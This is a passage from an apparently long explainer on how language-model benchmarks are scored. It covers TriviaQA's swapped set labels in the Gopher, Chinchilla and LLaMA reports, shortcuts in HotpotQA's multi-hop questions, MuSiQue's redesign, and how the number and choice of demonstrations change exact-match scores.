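Some of the remaining questions are also almost impossible to get right under exact match. One in the unfiltered development set asks what links 1 January 1660 and 31 May 1669, and the reference answer is "First and last entries in Samuel Pepys's diaries". A model that answered correctly would almost certainly phrase it differently. Few documents would contain exactly those words either, so the filter would probably have removed the question.

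### Gopher, Chinchilla and the swapped labels

Two reports from the AI company DeepMind let us make the same comparison for models that were prompted with demonstrations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and gives Gopher's results on only one version of TriviaQA. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters but was trained on more data, and gives results for both models on two versions.

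The second report labels these versions "filtered, dev" and "unfiltered, test", but the labels appear to be swapped. It describes the "filtered" set as the one used in earlier retrieval work, but Lee and colleagues state that they used the unfiltered version. It describes the "unfiltered" set as the one used for earlier language models and compares results on it with GPT-3's, but GPT-3's scores come from the Wikipedia test set, which is filtered. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 64.3% without demonstrations, 14.2 points above T5-11B and 3.8 points above the version with extra training. Those margins imply scores of 50.1% and 60.5% for T5, which match its results on the Wikipedia test set.

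*Atlas* (2022), a report on a retrieval system, has the same problem. It calls its hidden test set "unfiltered" but links to a leaderboard that *Entities as Experts* identifies as the one for the Wikipedia test set. The *LLaMA* report also seems to have copied these labels. Its "filtered" development set is probably the unfiltered one, since the report lists its scores beside the Gopher and Chinchilla results labeled "filtered".

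With the labels corrected, the results are:

| Model | Demonstrations | Unfiltered development set | Wikipedia test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0 | 43.5 | 52.8 | 9.3 |
| Gopher | 5 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 6.6 |
| Gopher | 64 | 57.2 | 61.3 | 4.1 |
| Chinchilla | 0 | 55.4 | 67.0 | 11.6 |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 64.1 | 73.2 | 9.1 |
| Chinchilla | 64 | 64.6 | 72.3 | 7.7 |

DeepMind did not fine-tune either model on TriviaQA for these tests, which is further evidence that the gap does not depend on extra training questions. However, the gap varies from 4 to 12 points and shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, so you can't convert a score from one version to the other by adding a fixed number of points.

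The versions of TriviaQA are easily mixed up. Gopher's original report lists Gopher's 57.2% with 64 demonstrations, from the unfiltered development set, beside GPT-3's 71.2%, from the Wikipedia test set. Those scores differ by 14 points, but Gopher scored 61.3% on the Wikipedia test set, about 10 points behind GPT-3.

The error can also hide a difference between models. With 64 demonstrations, the largest LLaMA model scored 73.0% on the unfiltered development set, only 1.8 points above GPT-3's 71.2% on the Wikipedia set. Chinchilla has scores on both sets, which allows an indirect comparison. It scored 8.4 points below LLaMA on the unfiltered set and 1.1 points above GPT-3 on the Wikipedia set, so LLaMA's real lead over GPT-3 was probably closer to nine points than to two.

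## HotpotQA: questions written to need two paragraphs

A reader can usually answer a question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA from one paragraph. For *HOTPOTQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues had crowd workers write questions meant to need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers call such questions multi-hop, where a hop is one step of finding a fact. According to *SAFE* (2026), HotpotQA is still widely used to test complex reasoning. However, several studies from 2019 found that people and models can often answer its questions from one paragraph, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model combined two facts.

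### How crowd workers wrote the questions

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets it was difficult to ask a meaningful multi-hop question. They therefore used links between Wikipedia articles to find related paragraphs. They extracted every link in the first paragraph of each article in an October 1, 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. If the first paragraph of article *a* links to article *b*, the first paragraphs of *a* and *b* form a candidate pair.

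One example in the HotpotQA paper of a question that needs two paragraphs is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke, then find his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

Many links between articles are a poor basis for questions. Articles often link to a country but have little else in common with it, and crowd workers struggle to write about technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. Yang and colleagues started with 591 categories of popular pages, tested sample pairs from each, and kept the categories that tended to allow a multi-hop question.

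The procedure used linked pairs three quarters of the time. Otherwise, it picked two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and the worker wrote a comparison question like "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" For some of these pairs, the worker had to write a yes-or-no question, because other comparisons can be answered from one article. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" needs only the article on Iron Maiden, while "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" needs both.

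Finally, the worker marked the supporting facts, the sentences a reader needs to reach the answer. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the release of the album "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun, with five sentences marked as supporting facts. Three are from the paragraph on Mother Love Bone, which identifies the member as Andrew Wood. The other two are from a paragraph on Malfunkshun's only album, which names Wood as the singer.

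HotpotQA's reading test scores both a system's answer and the sentences it selects as supporting facts. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) point out in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* that a system that selects one of two supporting facts and one irrelevant sentence gets an F1 of 0.5 for its explanation, even if the sentence it missed contains the answer. When they retrained a well-known system, about 12% of its answers came from outside the sentences it had selected. Closed-book testers score only the answer.

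### Why the development questions are the hard ones

Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions. They wanted difficult ones for testing, so they removed easier questions in two steps.

The HotpotQA team first looked for workers who mostly wrote single-hop questions, which need only one paragraph to answer. They read about three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample was single-hop, they moved all of that worker's questions to a group called "train-easy".

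They then tried the remaining questions on a reading model that combined the leading methods of 2018. They split the questions into three parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other two. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly and with high confidence, and these became "train-medium". Yang and colleagues divided the rest at random into hard training questions, development questions and two test sets:

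| Group | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Train-easy, mostly single-hop | 18,089 | Training |
| Train-medium | 56,814 | Training |
| Train-hard | 15,661 | Training |
| Development | 7,405 | Development |
| Test, ten paragraphs supplied | 7,405 | Hidden test |
| Test, all of Wikipedia | 7,405 | Hidden test |

The development questions therefore come from the third of the dataset that the 2018 model could not reliably answer. That model was given the right paragraphs, so the filter selected questions that were hard to answer from the text, which are not necessarily hard to answer from memory. Yang and colleagues also searched Wikipedia for the paragraphs needed to answer 1,000 questions from each group. The correct paragraphs ranked 288th on average for train-medium and 304th for the development set, so the evidence for the hard questions was not much harder to find.

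The filter also affects few-shot tests. If a tester draws demonstrations at random from the training set, 20% will come from train-easy, 63% from train-medium and only 17% from train-hard. A 5-shot prompt would contain, on average, one question from train-easy, which is mostly single-hop.

### Kinds of reasoning

Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and sorted them by the reasoning they required:

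| Reasoning | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Find a bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" |
| Compare two entities | 27% | "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" |
| Find the entity that has several properties | 15% | "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" |
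| Infer a property through a bridge entity | 6% | "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" |
| Combine more than two supporting facts | 2% | A question about towns that merged into a ward of Tokyo |
| Single-hop | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

The first three percentages describe only these 100 hard questions, although *HopWeaver* (2025) gives them as shares of the whole dataset. In a second sample, from train-medium and train-hard, 29% of the questions asked for an entity with several properties and 20% were comparisons.

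As in Natural Questions, answers can go out of date. The player in the table's first example is Buddy Hield, who was with the Sacramento Kings in the 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

HotpotQA tests reading systems in two settings. In the distractor setting, the system gets ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the worker saw when writing the question. The other eight are distractors, found by a keyword search with the question as the query. In the full-wiki setting, the system has to search the first paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles.

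Yang and colleagues' own model scored as follows on the development questions, in exact match:

| Setting | Bridge questions | Comparison questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 43.41 | 48.55 | 44.44 |
| Full wiki | 19.76 | 43.87 | 24.68 |

The score on bridge questions fell by more than half when the model had to search, while the score on comparison questions fell by about five points. Comparison questions usually name both entities, so a keyword search can find both articles. A bridge question about the singer of Radiohead doesn't contain the name "Thom Yorke", so his article is harder to find.

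The comparison scores may instead have held steady because the model was guessing. Most comparison questions have only two plausible answers, so picking one at random would get about half of them right, and the model did no better than that in either setting.

### Answering from one paragraph

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that could not combine paragraphs. BERT, a Google language model, read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

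This system reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development questions in the distractor setting. The best leaderboard result that Min and colleagues list from the time was 69.76, on the hidden test questions.

In one of their examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The worker who wrote it expected readers to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and the other nine are about nature reserves, islands and a French commune. A reader can go straight to the animal paragraph and find the former name.

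People can do this too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students in language processing 200 bridge questions from the development set. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored an F1 of 87.37. Another group saw nine, without the supposedly necessary gold paragraph that leads to the answer, and scored 82.06, only about five points lower.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was often enough:

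| Kind of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs two hops | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Ordinary single-hop question | 8% | When did the band Poison release a certain album? |

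They excluded the remaining 4% because the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous. The Hefferline question needs two hops because the distractors mention several universities. In the Corliss Archer question, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader can ignore the film. In the Kaiser question, the company had a single founder, so the clue about shipbuilding is unnecessary.

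These results seem to contradict Yang and colleagues, who judged only 6% of their sample to be single-hop. Part of the difference is that Yang and colleagues looked at the two gold paragraphs, while Min and colleagues also considered what a reader could rule out from the distractors. That explains the 35% of questions with weak distractors but not the 26% with redundant evidence, which can be answered from one paragraph whatever the others contain. For those questions, the two teams probably disagree about what counts as answering. In the Kaiser question, for example, a reader can find the founder's name in one paragraph but would need both to confirm every detail.

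Two other teams found similar shortcuts by different methods. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model to pick the sentence containing the answer while scoring each sentence separately. It picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. On SQuAD, where most questions need only one sentence, the same model scored 88.0%. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so 57.2% probably somewhat overestimates how many questions a single-hop system can answer.

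Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question asks what title Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a football organization's 1992 vote. Only one paragraph mentions such a vote, so a reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without knowing who the father is.

They then tested whether models use these shortcuts. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer (to "World's Best Defender", for example) and replaced the names that connected it to the other gold paragraph. The fake paragraph matches the last part of the question but is about someone else, so the original answer is still the only correct one. With four such paragraphs added for each paragraph containing the answer, a standard model's exact match fell from 42.32 to 26.67. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong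 one, its new answer included text from a fake paragraph 96% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the other results because it shows what the model relied on as well as what a reader could do in principle.

Comparison questions are harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules:

- 45% always need both paragraphs, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?"
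- 36% may need both. If Hot Rod turned out not to be a magazine, for example, a reader could answer "no" to "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" without checking the other.
- 17% need only one, such as "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?"

The one-paragraph system had an F1 of 54.46 on the first group and 56.16 on the second, both close to chance. It scored 70.54 on the third.

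### Better distractors and bigger searches

Stronger distractors did not force Min and colleagues' system to use two paragraphs either. To find them, they took the 50 paragraphs that best matched each question in a keyword search and kept the eight that their system ranked as most likely to contain the answer. The system's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 after they retrained it with distractors chosen in the same way.

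Another remedy is to make systems search all of Wikipedia. The one-paragraph system did badly in this setting, with an F1 that Min and colleagues give as 38.06 in their text and 38.40 in their tables. This partly answers the criticism, since a question with one plausible answer in ten paragraphs may have thousands in all of Wikipedia. For example, Wikipedia has articles on many actresses who held a government position.

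However, most of the drop could be due to the search. A keyword search for the bonobo question does not find the paragraph about bonobos, because the word is not in the question. Min and colleagues' system, which cannot combine paragraphs, scored 39.12 when they gave it 500 search results and 53.12 when they added the two gold paragraphs.

Later systems searched better by following links. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) reports that the top 20 keyword results included both gold paragraphs for only 35.1% of questions. This rose to 75.4% when the search also included articles linked from those results. Since Yang and colleagues used the same kind of links to create the bridge questions, HotpotQA may be unusually well suited to this method.

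### MuSiQue, a redesign

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to create questions that systems could not answer by skipping steps. They explain the problem with a simple model in which a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and so completes all *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*. If the system can also answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, and *r* is greater than *p*^*k*, it does better by skipping the earlier steps. With *p* = 0.8 and two steps, completing both succeeds 64% of the time, so a shortcut that works 70% of the time is the better strategy.

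MuSiQue takes single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including Natural Questions and SQuAD, and joins two questions if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

Before joining questions, Trivedi and colleagues applied two filters:

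1. They removed the linking name from the second question and gave a trained model the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, they rejected the question. Only 26.5% of second questions passed.
2. They gave a model the first question with no paragraphs at all, and rejected the question if the model's answer was too close to the reference. About three quarters passed.

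Crowd workers then rewrote the surviving combinations as natural questions. This produced 24,814 questions with two to four hops, each paired with 20 paragraphs. Of the 2,417 development questions, 1,252 have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

To compare the datasets fairly, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each. The scores are F1:

| Condition | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
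|---|---|---|
| People with all the paragraphs | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model using disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Model given only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), by the same researchers, defined disconnected reasoning as answering without using one supporting fact to find another. Models scored roughly half as much this way on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA, while people scored only 6.5 points lower. MuSiQue's filters account for much of the models' drop. When Trivedi and colleagues built a version without them, the score for reading one paragraph rose from 32.0 to 59.2.

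The second filter matters most for closed-book tests because it removed questions whose first step a model could answer from memory. A low closed-book score on MuSiQue is therefore partly due to deliberate filtering and is not directly comparable with a score on HotpotQA.

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced *2WikiMultiHopQA*, which hides the bridge differently, in questions such as "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" According to *ConRAG* (2026), merging two relations into one like this leaves no hint of the bridge entity, here Lincoln's mother. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions with a reference answer for every step, so a tester can see where a model went wrong.

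### What changes without the paragraphs

A closed-book model is given no distractor paragraphs, so it cannot find the answer by, for example, noticing that only one paragraph is about an animal. This should make some HotpotQA questions more multi-hop. Of the 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues examined, 27 needed two hops, and another 35 could be answered in one only because the distractors were weak. Up to 62 might therefore require two facts from a closed-book model. The 34 that had redundant evidence or were single-hop questions would still require only one.

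The wording of a question can also reveal the kind of answer it needs, or even the answer itself. One bridge question reads "Before I Go to Sleep stars an Australian actress, producer and occasional what?" Someone who has never heard of the film could reasonably guess the answer, "singer". Chen and Durrett tested this effect with a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA. A model given only the question and ten options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a model also given the paragraphs. They picked the wrong options at random from names in the paragraphs, so many were probably the wrong kind of answer. A normal closed-book test has no list of options, which makes guessing much harder for most bridge questions.

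Comparison questions, however, still include their possible answers, so random guessing works as well without the paragraphs as with them. A model can also copy the name from the question, so its answer is unlikely to be marked wrong because of wording.

How much this adds to a score depends on the share of comparison questions. At the 27% found in Yang and colleagues' sample, guessing at even odds would give 0.27 × 50 ≈ 13 points of exact match. But the share in the full development set is 20%, based on the 5,918 bridge questions and 1,487 comparison questions reported in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*. Yang and colleagues' results confirm this, since their distractor scores of 43.41 on bridge questions and 48.55 on comparison questions average to 44.44 only if about a fifth of the questions are comparisons. Their 27% came from a sample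 of 100 questions, which can easily be off by several points.

The corrected estimate is 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. The true floor may be slightly lower, because some comparison questions ask what two entities have in common and offer no options. By Min and colleagues' rules, at least 81% of comparison questions have two possible answers, so the floor is between about 8 and 10 points.

Real models may do better than even odds. A model that knows only that Doyle wrote in the nineteenth century can answer the birth-date question with some confidence, although it has recalled just one of the two facts. Other models may do worse because they decline to guess. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without documents got 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions right when the prompt told it to guess, and none when told not to.

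Lucky guesses on comparison questions make low scores look better than they are. Suppose a closed-book model scores 25 on the development set, with 10 of those points coming from such guesses. The other 15 come from bridge questions, which make up 80% of the set, so the model has answered only about 19% of them correctly. Testers can avoid this by reporting scores for the two kinds of question separately, as Yang and colleagues did.

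## Five or sixty-four demonstrations: what the number changes

Testers usually put either 5 or 64 demonstrations before each question from Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Meta tested twelve base models with both numbers. The models' average score on Natural Questions was 3.7 points higher with 64 demonstrations than with 5, while their average on TriviaQA was the same.

### Where 64 came from

The number 64 comes from the tests of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues tuned the number of demonstrations, up to as many as fit in the context window. Larger numbers usually, but not always, worked better. When a benchmark had separate development and test questions, they tried a few numbers on the development questions and used the best one for the test. They used 15 demonstrations for LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, 50 for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 100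 for OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. For Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, they used 64 each.

Xu, Shi and Choi (2023), in *RECOMP*, a study of how to shorten retrieved documents, measured the average length of five random demonstrations from each of our three benchmarks. Multiplying gives an estimate for 64:

| Benchmark | Tokens in 5 demonstrations | Tokens in 64 (estimate) |
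|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 110 | 1,408 |
| TriviaQA | 147 | 1,882 |
| HotpotQA | 149 | 1,907 |

These estimates are rough because GPT-3 divides text into tokens somewhat differently from the model in that study. By this estimate, 64 TriviaQA demonstrations would fill about 92% of GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, leaving little room beyond the test question and a short answer. If Brown and colleagues were trying powers of two, they had to stop at 64, because 128 demonstrations would not have fit for any of the three benchmarks.

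With 64 demonstrations per question, the 3,610 Natural Questions test questions require about 5.1 million tokens of demonstrations, compared with 0.4 million for five. Brown and colleagues had to process all of these tokens because they drew a new random set of demonstrations for every test question. A tester who uses the same set throughout can have the model process it once and reuse the result, which avoids most of the extra computation.

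### Why five became common

*Scaling Language Models*, the 2021 report on Gopher, gives Natural Questions scores for 0, 1, 5 and 64 demonstrations, and the LLaMA report later used the same four counts. Nobody seems to have shown that five is the best choice, and it is probably popular mostly out of habit and convenience.

Five demonstrations were already common on other benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, comes with its own examples, which Meta used for a 5-shot test in *LLaMA*. DeepMind also tested Gopher and Chinchilla on MMLU with five, and used five again for BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. A laboratory that runs dozens of benchmarks may well prefer to use the same number for most of them.

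Using few demonstrations also leaves room in the prompt for other text. Xu and colleagues put five demonstrations before a set of retrieved passages that were much longer than the demonstrations. Five is also few enough to prepare by hand, as Sun and colleagues did with their TriviaQA passages. They used only four demonstrations for HotpotQA, and they ran Natural Questions with both 5 and 64 to compare their results directly with those of other models.

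There is a better reason to stop at five, which is that most of the improvement has already happened by then.

### The same models with different numbers

The table below gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions. The GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla scores come from the reports by OpenAI and DeepMind. The rest come from the LLaMA report, which also lists scores for Google's PaLM models.

| Model | Parameters | 0 | 1 | 5 | 64 |
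|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 10.1 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 16.6 | – | 31.5 | 35.5 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 14.6 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 18.1 | 26.5 | – | 27.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 21.2 | 29.3 | – | 39.6 |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 16.8 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 20.1 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
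| LLaMA | 33 billion | 24.9 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 23.8 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 39.9 |

(The text of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* puts Gopher's 5-shot score at 21%, but its table has 24.5%, which matches Gopher's own report.)

Six of these models have scores for 0, 5 and 64 demonstrations on both benchmarks. The next table shows how many points they gained at each step. The TriviaQA figures are for the unfiltered development set, with the labels corrected as in the section on TriviaQA.

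| Model | Natural Questions, 0 to 5 | Natural Questions, 5 to 64 | TriviaQA, 0 to 5 | TriviaQA, 5 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 14.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Chinchilla | 14.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 5.2 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 8.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA 33B | 8.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 11.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

On both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the first five demonstrations raised scores more than the next 59 did. Those 59 still added three to five points on Natural Questions, but about one point or less on TriviaQA.

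*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next generation of models, has results for more models. It covers the four LLaMA models, four Llama 2 models and four from other developers (two called MPT and two called Falcon). The averages for these twelve are:

| Benchmark | 0 | 1 | 5 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.8 | 25.3 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
| TriviaQA | 70.6 | 74.0 | 76.7 | 76.6 |

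On Natural Questions, the first demonstration added 5.5 points, the next four added 3.8 and the remaining 59 added 3.7. All twelve models improved between 5 and 64 demonstrations, by 1.9 to 7.1 points. On TriviaQA, seven models improved and five got worse. The largest change was a drop of 3.5 points for the smaller Falcon model, and without it the average would have risen by 0.3 points.

The TriviaQA scores here are higher than in the first LLaMA report because Meta switched to the Wikipedia development questions. With 64 demonstrations, the largest LLaMA model scored 73.0 in the first report and 86.0 in the second.

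Scores without demonstrations can be misleading. With no demonstrations, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters scored 16.4 and 16.1 on Natural Questions, which could suggest that the larger model stores slightly less knowledge. With one demonstration, they scored 22.7 and 28.0.

### Why only Natural Questions keeps improving

Going from five to 64 demonstrations helped less on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, partly because models already get most TriviaQA questions right with five and have less room to improve. With five demonstrations, the twelve models in the Llama 2 report were wrong 70.9% of the time on Natural Questions and 23.3% of the time on TriviaQA. Going to 64 removed about one in 19 of the Natural Questions errors. Removing the same share of the TriviaQA errors would have raised that score by 1.2 points, but it did not rise at all.

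The result is similar on the harder, unfiltered TriviaQA questions. The four LLaMA models were wrong on 34.5% of them with five demonstrations. If their errors had fallen at the same rate as on Natural Questions, they would have gained 1.9 points, but they gained 0.8. Gopher gained only 0.2 points, even though it still got 43% of the questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve.

A crowded context window doesn't seem to explain why extra demonstrations help so little. A model might have trouble using all 64 TriviaQA demonstrations if they nearly fill a window of 2,048 tokens, the size LLaMA has. But Llama 2 has a window of 4,096 tokens, and its four models gained an average of 0.35 points between 5 and 64 demonstrations, about the same as the 0.33 points for the LLaMA models. Meta also trained two models that differed only in window size. With 64 demonstrations, both scored 25.5 on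 Natural Questions, and the one with the larger window scored slightly lower on TriviaQA (52.2 against 53.7).

A more plausible cause is a difference in style from the training text, which Brown and colleagues suspected for GPT-3. Quiz questions with short answers are common on the web, and TriviaQA's alias lists cover many differences in wording. The reference answers in Natural Questions are whatever words an annotator selected on a Wikipedia page, so a model has more to learn about which answers count as correct.

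GPT-3's smaller versions provide some support for this. Brown and colleagues observed that the gap between scores with and without demonstrations often grows with model size. On Natural Questions it grew from 13.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter version to 15.3 for the 175-billion-parameter one. On TriviaQA it shrank from 15.7 points to 6.9. The largest model could apparently recognize a quiz question with much less help from demonstrations, but no version could do the same for the Google searches in Natural Questions.

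The demonstrations after the fifth seem to do more than shorten answers. When Sun and colleagues gave a PaLM model 64 demonstrations instead of 5, its exact match on Natural Questions rose by 3.2 points and its F1 by 3.7. F1 already gives partial credit to a correct answer with extra words, so shortening answers alone would have raised exact match much more than F1, and some answers must also have changed in content. For example, the model may have become better at choosing the answer annotators would have picked when several were possible.

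### What demonstrations can teach

Sun and colleagues' five TriviaQA demonstrations all have short answers: "9th" (for a question about Beethoven's last symphony), "Deliverance", "London Bridge", "Chicago" and "Montgomery, Al". A model can infer from them that its answer should be short. It can also infer where to stop, because each answer is followed by a new line and another question.

Five examples give a model less evidence than 64 about how detailed an answer should be. In this set, only one of the two American cities is given with its state, so the model has no clear guidance about whether to include the state. Sixty-four examples could at least show which form is more common.

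DeepMind found that even with 64 demonstrations, Gopher tended to add extra information, and many of its correct answers got no credit. When one question asked for the three phases of blood clotting, Gopher listed "Platelet plug formation, blood coagulation, and fibrinolysis", but the accepted answers were either "blood coagulation" or "vasoconstriction" alone. Another question asked how long one cycle of precession, a slow wobble of Earth's axis, takes. Gopher answered 25,700 years, and the reference answer was 26,000. Demonstrations might teach a model to name one item when a question asks for three, but they could hardly teach it to match the rounding on a particular Wikipedia page.

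If demonstrations mainly teach the form of an answer, it should not matter much whether their answers are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested this on classification and multiple-choice tasks by replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones, and performance barely fell. The demonstrations helped by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. Even random English words worked better as labels than no labels.

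A classification task may have only two labels, so even a wrong label shows the model one of its two options. In closed-book question answering, a wrong answer shows only what kind of answer to give, such as a person's name. That may be enough to help. By the estimate given earlier, about ten of 64 random Natural Questions demonstrations would have answers that experts considered wrong, yet models still did better with 64 than with five. This is weak evidence, since the models might have improved more if those ten answers had been correct.

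### What demonstrations cannot teach

By a rough calculation, random demonstrations rarely reveal a test answer. Suppose that each test question had one matching question, asking for the same fact, among the 79,168 training questions of the open version. A random set of 64 would include the match with a probability of 64 ÷ 79,168, or about 0.08%. Across the 3,610 test questions, this would reveal about three answers. The actual number must be lower, since many test questions have no match.

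So if a model has not stored a fact, random demonstrations will not help it answer, except by encouraging a better guess. DeepMind's results for smaller versions of Gopher on Natural Questions fit this:

| Parameters | 0 | 5 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 417 million | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| 7.1 billion | 6.1 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| 280 billion | 10.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |

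With 64 demonstrations, the smallest model still answered fewer than one question in a hundred correctly, while the largest model's score rose by 18 points. The gap reflects more than stored knowledge, because small models are also worse at picking up a pattern from a prompt. A test without demonstrations can badly underestimate a model. Given 64 demonstrations, the 7.1-billion-parameter version beat the full-sized Gopher with none, although the smaller model surely stored less knowledge.

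### Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

Two prompts with the same number of demonstrations can give different scores. In an extreme example from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 labelled film reviews as positive or negative, using a prompt with one demonstration of each kind. Its accuracy was 88.5% when the negative demonstration came first and 51.3%, close to chance, when the positive one did.

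The way a prompt is written can bias a model towards one label, regardless of the review's content. The paper's remedy, calibration, measures this bias by replacing the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels equal probability. If "positive" gets a higher probability, the tester rescales the probabilities to make them equal, then applies the same correction to real reviews. In a test with one demonstration, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.5% to 74.2%, and combining three meaningless inputs raised it to 79.0%. A string of random letters worked just as well, with 79.3%.

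Most closed-book questions are less vulnerable to this problem, because a slight preference for one of thousands of possible answers cannot determine the results on half the test. The yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA are an exception. If all the yes-or-no demonstrations in a prompt have the answer "yes", a model may favor that answer, and calibration could help.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect on TriviaQA by testing UL2 with five different random sets of five demonstrations, in random order. Exact match averaged 48.42, with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Changing the demonstrations typically moved the score by less than a point, far less than on the film reviews.

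Testers can also select demonstrations deliberately. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) describes a method that searches the training data for the examples most similar to each test question and puts those in the prompt. GPT-3 did much better with these examples than with random ones, even when it got fewer of them. It also improved as the pool of training examples to search grew.

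This has at least two possible explanations. A similar question may show more exactly what kind of answer to give. If the test question asks who voices a cartoon character, another question about a voice actor is a better example than one about a river. The similar question may also have the same answer, which the model could then copy from the prompt. The calculation above assumed random selection, which would almost always miss a test question's near-duplicate, while a good similarity search would almost always find it. Both explanations predict better results with a larger pool, so that finding does not favor either one.

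The second possibility is a serious problem for a closed-book test, because the tester has in effect given the model a small collection of documents to search. A score with selected demonstrations shows how well the whole system works, but it is not comparable with a score from random demonstrations, even if both are "5-shot".

### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large this effect typically is. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly,

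standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

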